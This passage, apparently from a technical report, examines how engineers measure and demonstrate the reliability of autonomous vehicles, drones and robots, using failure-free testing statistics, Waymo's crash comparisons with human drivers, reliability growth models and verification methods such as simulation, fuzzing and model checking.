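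Robot developers also share training data and base models. The five models in RoboLab were all trained on DROID, a public collection of robot demonstrations. In MESA's two-armed tasks, π0 and another model built on the same base, PaliGemma, each succeeded in about 11% of trials with unfamiliar categories of object. GR00T N1.6, which has a different base, succeeded in 26.1%. This is only weak evidence that a shared base can produce a shared weakness, because two models can have similar average success rates without failing on the same trials.

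Models trained on the same demonstrations do not always have the same weaknesses. ΔWAM handles a changed starting pose well but a moved camera badly. The method in *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) raised the success rate with a moved camera from 80.2% to 88.4%, but improved results for a changed starting pose by only 0.3 points. A robotaxi company that buys a second detector from another supplier may well gain some protection against shared mistakes, though it would have to measure how much.

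### Can enough data remove the rare errors?

Defenders of learned components argue that large fleets solve much of this problem because they encounter rare situations often enough to provide training examples. The unusual tram stop that one car encounters about once every 500 days would come up about six times a day across a fleet of 3,000 cars, which could collect more than 2,000 examples in a year.

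The strongest experimental support comes from LIBERO-Plus, in which Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. The model's success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, cutting failures by a factor of about six, but its success rate from a different starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Because they made the training and test variations with similar automated methods, the camera result mainly shows that data can fix a problem engineers already know about.

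Newer models also do better in ways that don't depend on one benchmark's extra data. π0.5 averages 84.6% across the changes in LIBERO-Plus, according to *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). On a real robot with unfamiliar object positions, lighting and backgrounds, the model in *WLA³* (2026) succeeded in 81.9% of trials, 15.7 percentage points more than π0.5. Wilcox and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1-Sol, a general language model, on the two-armed robot without training it on their demonstrations. It succeeded in 41.2% of trials on the standard tasks and 52.4% with object categories that were new to the other models, while π0.5 fell from 68.7% to 18.6%. Broad training seems to have prevented a similar drop in GPT-6.1-Sol, though it had only ten attempts per task.

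There is also good evidence that learned perception beats hand-written rules, at least for recognizing objects. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a neural network that learned its own visual features failed to include the right label among its five guesses on 15.3% of images. The best rival, which relied on features designed by people, failed on 26.2%. Nobody has since written a set of rules that recognizes pedestrians as well as a trained network does. Returning to such rules would make errors easier to explain but probably much more common.

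The evidence for fleet data is less direct, because operators rarely publish error rates for particular situations before and after retraining. They can also collect examples of an error only if a person or system notices it. If a car fails to detect a person at the roadside and passes without hitting her, its log may look like that of an empty street. Errors that cause hard braking or a call for help are much easier to find.

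Weapons have less of this advantage, since most spend little time in combat before an army has to rely on them. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, expects AI weapons to have the same kinds of hidden failures as driverless cars and argues that only real-world testing can uncover them. A robotaxi company can collect images of snow every winter, but an army may not know where it will fight next, and an enemy can change the appearance of its vehicles once it learns what the model recognizes.

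## How much test experience would show that a machine is reliable enough?

To show with 95% confidence that a machine fails less than once in a million miles, engineers need about three million miles without a failure. The same threefold ratio applies to any target, so testing for very rare failures can take impractically long. Driverless fleets have now covered enough miles to settle some questions about injuries this way, but not yet about deaths.

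Suppose a car has a chance *R* of failing in each mile, and every mile is independent of the others. Its chance of completing *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *R*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*Rn*) when *R* is small. Engineers choose *n* so that a car with failure rate *R* would have only a 5% chance of getting through:

e^(−*Rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln 20 / *R* ≈ 3/*R*

The 95% means that a car that bad or worse would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the car is good, which also depends on how likely the car was to be good before the test.

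Modest reliability targets require a manageable number of tests. If a drone lands 300 times without crashing, testers can be 95% confident that it crashes on fewer than 1% of landings. If it crashes once during the test, they need 474 landings in total to support the same claim.

| Failures during the test | Length of test | To show under 1% of landings | To show under 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles |
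|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*R* | 300 landings | 275 million miles |
| 1 | 4.74/*R* | 474 landings | 435 million miles |
| 2 | 6.30/*R* | 630 landings | 578 million miles |

The last column uses the death rate on American roads in 2013. The figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock, published by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that a car is 20% better than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, because a small difference is harder to detect. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that cars were safe, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they went on sale.

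Fleets have grown faster than RAND could have assumed. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance RAND had calculated was needed. But it did so by carrying paying passengers, so most of the evidence came after the cars were in service.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators commonly expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. By the same rule, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure to show this, or about 342,000 years on one computer. Ten thousand computers running in parallel would still take 34 years.

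In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could avoid the need for an impractical amount of testing. They rejected extrapolating from the improvement seen during testing, because they found that this still required too much testing. They also rejected running separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities, because this assumes that the programs fail independently, which Knight and Leveson had disproved.

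Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit in the same year from a Bayesian starting point. Suppose an engineer begins with no idea of a program's failure rate, treating all rates as equally plausible, and then watches it run for *t* hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another *s* hours without one is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. For a 95% chance of running the next million hours without a failure, it must already have run 19 million without one. Both men defend the use of probabilities for software, so they objected to the size of the claims. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

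### When the miles don't count

The calculation assumes that the machine stays the same during and after the test, but every software update changes it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that testing supports a reliability claim only if engineers test the same version of the software that the claim covers. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, arrived with a new release after many millions of miles on earlier ones. However, a company that counted only miles on its latest version would have to restart its count every few weeks.

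It also assumes that each mile is an independent trial. A car that drives the same 50-mile loop 20,000 times logs a million miles, but the repeated laps add little evidence about faults triggered by the shape of a junction. They provide better evidence about how the car handles cyclists, because the other traffic changes from lap to lap.

Correlation between cars reduces the evidence in the same way. If *N* cars drive on the same day and the correlation between their failures is *r*, they give an estimate of the average failure rate only as precise as one from *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*] independent cars. For 1,000 cars, that is equivalent to about 91 independent cars if the correlation is 0.01, and about ten if it is 0.1. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adapts the statistics to cases where one failure makes the next more likely, by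 adding a second unknown for the chance that a failure follows a failure.

Finally, test conditions have to resemble the conditions of use. Waymo notes that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall. Suppose a car with a perfect record there moves to a city where 1% of its miles are snowy. If it caused one death per 917,000 snowy miles, those deaths alone would equal the number human drivers cause in all conditions over the same total mileage. The car's 275 million miles without snow would not have revealed the problem. Engineers can look for such failures in simulation, where they can create as much snow as they need.

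### Counting failures as engineers fix them

During development, machines fail, engineers repair the faults, and failures usually become less frequent. *Reliability growth models* use the pattern of past failures to predict future ones. Larry Crow, a statistician at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), developed a widely used one in the 1970s. In the Crow-AMSAA model, the expected number of failures by time *t* is

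*a* × *t*^*b*

where *a* sets the scale and *b* shows the direction. If *b* is 1, failures keep arriving at a constant rate. If *b* is below 1 the machine is improving, and if it is above 1 the machine is getting worse. The failure rate at any moment is *abt*^(*b* − 1).

Suppose a prototype robot fails 20 times in its first 100 hours and 40 times in its first 400. Four times the hours produced twice the failures, so *b* is 0.5 and *a* is 2.

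| Hours | Expected failures so far | Current rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | One per 10 hours |
| 400 | 40 | One per 20 hours |
| 1,600 | 80 | One per 40 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | One per 1,000 hours |

The model helps a manager decide whether another three months of testing is worth the money. It also shows how slowly testing and fixing improve reliability, since this robot would need a million hours of testing to reach one failure in 1,000.

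The model assumes that the past trend will continue, but a bad fix can interrupt it. Suppose an update at 400 hours adds a fault that causes one failure every 50 hours. Over the next 100 hours, the model predicts 4.7 failures, but the expected number is now 6.7. A difference of two could easily be chance, so the engineers would probably not notice the new fault. The model also ignores severity. A dropped parcel and a crushed hand each count as one failure, so *b* can stay below 1 while the failures become more dangerous.

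Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's *disengagements*, the occasions when a test driver takes over. They recommended the models for planning tests. In an extended version published the following year, they warned against using such trends to claim that a car is safe. Disengagements can fall because the car has improved or because its drivers have come to trust it.

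### The trouble with mean time between failures

Manufacturers often quote a *mean time between failures*, which is the total operating time divided by the number of failures. It is useful for parts such as bearings and batteries. If a fleet's motors average 1,000 hours between failures and the fleet flies 10,000 hours a month, the operator needs about ten spare motors a month.

The mean time between failures is much less informative about a software fault that causes failures only under a specific condition. Suppose 1,000 drones have each flown 100 hours when they all fail on a date their software cannot handle. The fleet had flown 100,000 hours without a failure until then, and its mean time between failures is now 100 hours. Neither figure would have helped anyone predict the failure, and the second doesn't help predict later ones, because that date won't occur again.

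### Adding what engineers already know

Besides test miles, a machine's makers usually have evidence from design analysis, simulations and perhaps a proof that a simple emergency-braking system does what it should. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines such evidence with operating experience. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied it to RAND's question in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

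Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior belief, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could defend one, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the details they made up. The conservative method requires only a target failure rate, ε, and the engineers' confidence, θ, that the machine has met it. Of all the complete prior beliefs that fit those two numbers, it uses the one that gives the least reassuring answer.

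If the test produces no failures, the least reassuring belief is that a good car only just meets the target, and a bad car only just misses the rate *p* that the engineers want to demonstrate. A car that narrowly misses is the hardest kind to catch. The probability that the car is good enough after *n* miles is then

θe^(−ε*n*) / [θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pn*)]

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives

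*n* = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (*p* − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set *p* at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of that rate. They calculated the first and third rows below, and the same formula gives the others.

| Confidence before road testing that the car is 100 times safer than humans | Miles without a death to show it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
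| 95% | None |

Strong engineering evidence can therefore cut RAND's distance by three quarters, but engineers who start out doubtful need to drive much further than RAND said. The last row shows the method's main weakness. An engineer who starts 95% sure doesn't have to test at all, so the result depends on whether that confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how many similar systems, checked in similar ways, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. A maker of nuclear protection systems may have such a record, but driverless cars are too new to have much of one, so 90% confidence that an untried car is 100 times safer than a human driver would be difficult to defend.

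With 90% prior confidence, one death during testing raises the requirement under this method from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. After a death, the least reassuring belief is that good cars are almost perfect. Such cars would hardly ever kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that the tested car is not one of them.

The method can also carry evidence from one software version to the next, or from one city to another. Suppose a car has just passed its test with 69 million miles, and its makers update it. If they are 99% sure that the new version is no worse, they need about 19 million more miles without a death. If they are only 80% sure, they need around 170 million, more than the original test required. Zhao and colleagues explain this larger requirement by the difference in starting beliefs. The makers started with 90% confidence that the old version met a very demanding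 target, but they are only 80% sure that the new one is no worse than the old.

The method can't support a claim stronger than the original target, however much failure-free driving is recorded, because the engineers never stated any belief beyond that target. The method also depends on good records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can stop a car from carrying out a dangerous manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not stopping a dangerous manoeuvre. If the log records only that the monitor failed, not how, even a deliberately cautious analysis can make it look dangerously better than it is. Better logs are hard to produce because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the car had to brake. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened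 if it hadn't.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so fleets can produce useful evidence about them sooner. Waymo publishes the largest comparison, which covers its driverless miles on ordinary streets up to June 2026.

| Crashes involving | Per million miles, Waymo | Per million miles, human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
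| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with federal regulators. For the human benchmark, it uses police reports from the same areas, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Its researchers describe the method in peer-reviewed papers. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

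The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which is awaiting peer review, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles. Companies must report scrapes that a human driver would ignore, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes by all companies and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, based on only two crashes.

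The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues at IIHS use 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Waymo's benchmark also concentrates on the busy streets where its cars drive, while the IIHS benchmark averages over the whole urban area. Waymo's choice is probably fairer to a taxi service, but its cars had 76% fewer injury crashes in the city than even the lower IIHS benchmark.

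Empty cars lower the injury figures because nobody inside can get hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had no one on board. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the size of this effect across several companies. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 66% of those involving human-driven cars, 28% of those involving all driverless cars, and 44% of those involving driverless cars with passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between human-driven and driverless cars. They can't explain the whole safety record, because Waymo's airbag figures are just as good as its injury figures, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

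Jang used a language model to classify the crash reports, and the study compares the shares of different crash types, not how often crashes happen. Its results are still consistent with driverless cars driving cautiously. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle.

Two groups with different methods and different interests found large reductions in Waymo's injury crashes on city streets compared with human drivers. For those crashes, it is now hard to maintain the position in the title of journalist David Zipper's January 2026 Bloomberg article, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. That position remains reasonable for other companies, because no rule requires operators to publish their mileage and only Waymo does so in enough detail to calculate a crash rate, according to IIHS's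 *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

### Can anyone compare deaths yet?

Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. (RAND's rate was lower because it counted deaths on all roads, while IIHS counted every vehicle involved and left out freeways, which are safer per mile.) At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million Waymo miles that IIHS studied. Waymo was in none, but average human drivers would also have had about a one-in-three chance of being in none.

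The same rate gives about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo's record would be significantly better only if its cars had been in no more than one. Two would be too many, because average human drivers would do at least that well about 6% of the time. A single crash can change the answer, and so can the choice of which crashes to count. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo's method includes crashes regardless of fault, which is consistent with the human figures but makes the count a poor measure of its software's quality.

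Waymo also combines the miles from all its software releases, because separating them would weaken the statistics. That is true for deaths, but 20 million miles on one release would be enough to compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers. At the rates in the table, human drivers would have about 75 injury crashes in that distance and Waymo about 13. But 20 million miles would not reliably show whether one release was 30% worse than the last, because the expected difference is only about four crashes.

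### A good average and a bad fault

A fleet can have a low crash rate even if every car has a serious fault, partly because the rate leaves out many failures. Waymo knew of no collisions from its school-bus fault when it filed its recall, so those violations did not affect its crash rate. Its cars also drove into closed freeway lanes, but the comparison covers only surface streets. The cars that blocked San Francisco's roads during the power cut could delay an ambulance without hitting anything.

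Even a fault that injures people can be hard to detect in an overall crash rate. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes over 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. A fault that caused one more injury crash every 20 million miles would add about 14. The reduction would fall from 82% to 81%, a change that chance alone could easily produce. The rate also wouldn't show whether those 14 crashes all happened at the same kind of junction, which an engineer might notice by looking at them together.

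The average also doesn't show when crashes happen. Suppose an earthquake triggered a hidden fault in 3,000 Waymo cars, and one in ten of them had an injury crash that day. The fault would not have appeared in the record before then. Waymo's total would rise to 483 injury crashes, still 53% fewer than human drivers over the same distance, but the city's ambulances would have had to reach 300 of those crashes on the day of the earthquake.

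## Which methods find faults before machines are deployed?

No single method finds every kind of fault before deployment. Tests expose code that breaks its specification, and simulation covers situations too rare or dangerous to stage on a road. Mathematical proof can cover every case of a narrow question. But these methods mostly check a machine against written requirements, so engineers use hazard analysis to look for missing ones.

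### Tests with a known answer

A requirement-based test starts from one line of the specification. To check that a drone flies back to its launch point when it loses its radio link, a tester cuts the link and sees whether the drone returns. A failure usually means a programming fault. The test can't show that the requirement itself is wrong, as it was for a drone launched from a boat that then moved.

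Engineers also rerun old tests after every change to catch regressions. *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (Timperley, Afzal and colleagues, 2018) describes how the developers of the drone autopilot ArduPilot did this. For each change, an automatic system compiled the code, put a simulated vehicle through a fixed series of commands, sent it on a programmed mission and checked its flight logs. The simulator ran at ten times normal speed. At the time, the project had 35 tests for the 15,002 lines of code specific to copters, four for ground vehicles and none for submarines.

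Regression tests catch faults only in behaviour that someone has thought to check. A short test, for example, would probably have missed the Patriot's clock fault.

### Combinations, random inputs and unknown answers

Some faults appear only when several settings have particular values at the same time. In *combinatorial testing*, engineers supply the settings and their possible values, and a program returns a short list of tests that covers combinations of them. Ten settings with three values each can combine in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways, but 15 well-chosen tests are enough to include every pair of values from different settings, because each test covers 45 pairs.

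Combinatorial testing works because most failures depend on only a few conditions. In 2004, Richard Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and his colleagues reported on failures in a NASA database system. A single value was enough to trigger 67% of the failures, and 93% required no more than two. A car that fails only when a tram stop, low sun and a van coincide could still pass tests of every pair of conditions. Tests of every three-way combination would catch the failure, provided the testers had listed low sun as a condition.

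A *fuzzer* generates large numbers of random or malformed inputs and keeps varying the ones that make the program do something new. Testers don't have to predict what will trigger a fault, so fuzzers are good at finding missing checks and memory errors. A fuzzer also needs a way to recognise a failure, called an *oracle*. The simplest oracle checks whether the program crashes, but it would miss most faults in a drone. Of the 228 ArduPilot faults that Timperley and colleagues studied, only six crashed the program or probably would have, while 205 made the vehicle behave wrongly while the software kept running. Fuzzers for vehicles therefore check for collisions, broken traffic rules or unstable flight.

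Sometimes nobody knows the right output, such as the exact steering angle for a photograph of a road. *Metamorphic testing* checks a relation between two outputs instead. In 2019, Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun tested the obstacle detector in Baidu's Apollo driving system by adding random points to laser scans, outside the area where the car would drive. The extra points should never make the detector lose an obstacle on the road, but it lost one in 2.7% of scans with ten added points and in about a third with 1,000.

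Metamorphic tests miss errors that are the same in both outputs. A detector that overlooks a pedestrian both in clear weather and in fog is consistent, so it passes.

### Real computers and obstacle courses

In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, the machine's own computer runs its software while a simulator supplies the sensor signals and receives the commands. This can reveal missed deadlines, memory shortages and mismatches between devices, which may not show up on a desktop computer. Such faults were rare in ArduPilot, where only ten of the 228 faults needed particular hardware, and four of those ten affected lights or sounds.

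NIST and its partners developed standard test courses for response robots, which police and rescue teams send into collapsed buildings or towards suspected bombs. The courses test how well a robot crosses rough ground, using ramps, stairs, gaps and uneven floors made of wooden blocks of set heights. Anyone can build the same course and compare two robots, or one robot before and after an update.

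The test records the number of successful repetitions and the time they took. By the calculation in the previous section, 30 repetitions without a failure show with 95% confidence that the robot fails on fewer than about 10% of attempts. That limit applies only to the test course, not to wet rubble. People usually drive these robots by remote control, so the results depend partly on the driver's skill.

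### What simulation could have caught

In a typical set-up, described in ArduPilot's *Simulation* guide, the autopilot's firmware sends motor commands to a model of the vehicle's physics. The model returns the resulting position and speed, as sensors would on a real flight. When the firmware runs on an ordinary computer, engineers call this *software in the loop*.

Timperley and colleagues expected most real faults to be hard to reproduce this way. They picked out 228 changes that repaired faults from the 29,081 made to ArduPilot's code up to October 2017, and two of the researchers independently judged what it would take to trigger each fault.

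| What the fault needed | Faults (of 228) |
|---|---|
| Particular hardware | 10 |
| Several events at once | 13 |
| Particular surroundings, such as wind | 22 |
| A particular configuration | 81 |

At most 45 of the 228 faults needed special hardware, simultaneous events or particular surroundings. A fairly simple simulator could therefore have triggered at least 183 faults (80%) if run with the right settings and commands. In one case, a missing line of code made a copter start a motor after it was ordered to release its parachute. Two commands in a simulator can reproduce that fault.

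This is good evidence that many robot developers could find more faults at their desks. However, it comes from one autopilot with a relatively simple design and, like other repository studies, is biased towards faults that are easy to notice and repair. Timperley and colleagues also judged many of the faults by reading the repairs, without running the defective versions.

The count also gives a corrupted log the same weight as a crash. *Avis* (2021) examined faults in ArduPilot and PX4 and found that errors in handling sensors accounted for 20% of the reported faults but 40% of those that crashed the drone. Developers checked the code that handles sensor failures in small, isolated tests, but not thoroughly across different surroundings. A simulator never runs that code if every sensor works, so engineers have to make simulated sensors fail on purpose, at many points in a flight.

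Many robotics developers test in simulation, but fewer automate those tests. Afsoon Afzal and colleagues surveyed 82 robotics developers for *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020). Of these, 85% had used simulation for testing, and 60% of that group had made it part of their automated tests. The obstacles included differences between simulation and reality, the work of building scenarios, and simulators that were unreliable or gave different results each time. The survey reached people through online robotics forums, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

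Afzal's team also interviewed 12 practitioners from 11 companies and institutions about testing in general. The practitioners complained about simulators, but also about the complexity of the real world, a lack of shared standards and the difficulty of integrating parts from different suppliers. A better simulator would help with only some of these problems.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

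If engineers simulate ordinary traffic at random, most runs will be uneventful. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes a way to search for the most likely path to a failure. For a driverless car, it could work like this:

1. Engineers list the disturbances that can occur at each moment, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian speeding up, and give each a probability.
2. A search program chooses the disturbances, and the simulator plays out the result.
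3. The program scores the run by adding up the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities, so unlikely events lower the score. If the car didn't fail, it also subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance by which the car avoided a collision.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm uses the scores to choose better disturbances, and the process repeats, often thousands of times.

Suppose a pedestrian can cause a collision either by pausing, turning back and then speeding up, each with a probability of one in ten, or by leaping into the road, with a probability of one in 100,000. The three movements together have a probability of one in 1,000, so they get the higher score.

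The search needs no access to the system's internal workings. Lee used it to find the most likely near-collisions involving a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. An extension looks for situations in which one system fails and another doesn't. Engineers could use it to find regressions between two versions of the same software. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning turned up failures that were more probable than those found by an older search algorithm.

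But the most likely failure may not be the most useful one to know about. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report that the search tends to find collisions the car could not have avoided, and to repeat the same types. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a wider range of failures. Failures may still exist when the search finds none, and it doesn't measure how often the ones it finds will happen.

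### Estimating how often a rare failure happens

*Importance sampling* estimates the frequency of a rare failure by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for the exaggeration. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of scenario *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the simulation, the estimate from *n* runs is

P(failure) ≈ (1/*n*) × sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the runs that failed

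Suppose the car ahead of a driverless car brakes violently on one trip in 10,000, and the driverless car hits it on 10% of those trips but on no others. The chance of a collision is then one in 100,000 per trip, so 10,000 ordinary simulated trips would probably contain no collision.

Engineers can instead make the car ahead brake violently in half of the runs. Each collision then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 10,000 runs they can expect about 500 collisions, which gives

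500 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.00001

This is the right answer, with a typical error of about 4%. Ordinary simulation would need about 53 million runs to be as precise.

The precision can be misleading, though. If real drivers brake violently on one trip in 1,000, the true risk is ten times the estimate, and more runs won't correct the error. The estimate also leaves out any danger that the engineers didn't put into the simulator.

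### How often simulation gets the verdict wrong

If a simulator is easier than reality, engineers will trust a machine that later fails, and if it is harder, they will waste time on failures that never happen in the real world. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured both errors with a small model car on indoor tracks. They tested two driving programs, one that steered directly from camera images with a neural network and one that located obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path.

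They ran matching tests in four ways: with a real car and real sensors, entirely in simulation, with a real car that received simulated sensor data, and with a real car whose real sensor data had simulated objects added. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the track.

| Program and course | Real | Simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, blended sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
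| Depth sensor, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

On the hard course, simulation missed every failure of the depth-sensor program and showed failures of the camera program that did not happen in reality. On an easier course, neither program failed under any method. When the researchers gave the depth-sensor program the true positions of the obstacles, it completed the hard course every time, both in reality and in simulation. Its failures therefore came from perception, which the simulator had made too easy.

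The numbers are small. If simulation and reality had the same failure rate, chance would still produce a split as uneven as four failures to none about 8% of the time, but five to none less than 1% of the time. Tests with a model car indoors also can't show how large the gap between simulation and reality is for a full-size car in traffic.

Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, described the same weakness. They said a simulator may be good enough for testing how a car plans its route but unsuitable for testing what it perceives. Lighting, shadows and reflections are expensive to reproduce.

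Research hasn't yet shown which differences between simulation and reality matter most. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies. Of these, 76% tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, but only 61 (26%) measured more than one of its main aspects, such as sensor data, driving behaviour and safety outcomes. More realistic images don't guarantee that a simulated pass or fail will match a real one. Until companies can show that their simulated results match real ones, they should repeat important simulated tests of perception with real sensors.

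### Proving that a stopped car stays stopped

*Model checking* examines every state a machine can reach within a model, whereas even a large number of tests and simulations covers only some of the possible cases. Engineers describe the machine as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and write down a property it must always have. A program then either confirms that the property always holds in the model or returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that breaks it.

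Waymo's school-bus rule is a good example. Engineers can write it in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about time:

G [ (stopped ∧ arm out) → (stopped W arm retracted) ]

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". W, the "weak until", means the car stays stopped until the arm is retracted, or forever if it never is. An ordinary "until" would also require the arm to retract eventually, which the car can't control.

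A toy model with three yes-or-no variables has eight possible states. The variables are whether the car is stopped, whether its arm is out, and whether the software estimates that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. The car must stay put while the arm is out and must move if it is blocking a priority vehicle, and the second rule overrides the first. The checker starts with the car stopped, the arm out and no blocking. When it changes the estimate to "blocking", the car drives off with the arm still out, which gives a two-step counterexample to the first rule.

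The checker would find this conflict no matter how rarely the estimate was "blocking". Tests could easily miss the conflict until a change like Waymo's update made it common. If engineers give staying stopped the higher priority, the checker can confirm that no sequence of events of any length makes the car in the model move too early.

That would be a proof about the software's variables and not about the street. If the car's perception misses the bus, "arm out" is false inside the software, so the rule never applies and the car satisfies it while driving past. If a van hides the arm for a moment and the software concludes that the arm has retracted, the car may leave. A remote assistant's wrong answer could have the same effect. To extend the proof to real buses, engineers would also need

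G (arm really out → software registers arm out)

Nobody can prove this for a camera system, because nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels show an extended stop arm.

The formula also doesn't require the car to stop. A car that never stops for school buses satisfies it, so the engineers need a second rule that requires stopping.

The main practical limit on model checking is the number of possible states. Thirty yes-or-no variables give more than a billion, and 100 give more than 10³⁰. Model checkers can often treat large groups of states together, but engineers still usually check a small part of a machine or a simplified model of it. If they leave a faulty detail of the code out of the model, the proof won't reveal it.

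### Proof for things that move

Speeds and distances vary continuously, so a program can't list every value. *Reachability analysis* instead calculates a region that contains every position and speed the machine could reach, and checks whether that region overlaps with anything dangerous.

Suppose a car travels at between 9.5 and 10.5 metres per second, takes between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds to start braking, and slows by between 5 and 7 metres per second every second. The shortest and longest stopping distances are

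- 9.5 × 0.2 + 9.5² / (2 × 7) ≈ 8.3 metres
- 10.5 × 0.5 + 10.5² / (2 × 5) ≈ 16.3 metres

The car will provably stop in time for every combination of values in those ranges if it detects the bus at 20 metres, but there is no such proof for 15 metres.

For more complicated machines, tools usually calculate a region somewhat larger than the true one. A safety proof based on the larger region is still valid, but an overlap with an unsafe region may be a false alarm. The proof no longer holds if ice reduces the car's braking below the assumed range.

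### From small networks to large ones

A neural network is a very long formula, so mathematicians can prove things about it even though nobody wrote its rules. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises uncrewed aircraft when to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about running it on certified aircraft computers. Researchers then replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

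Developers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice at a position between the tested ones. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues therefore tried to prove properties of the networks, for example that they never advise an unnecessary turn in certain situations.

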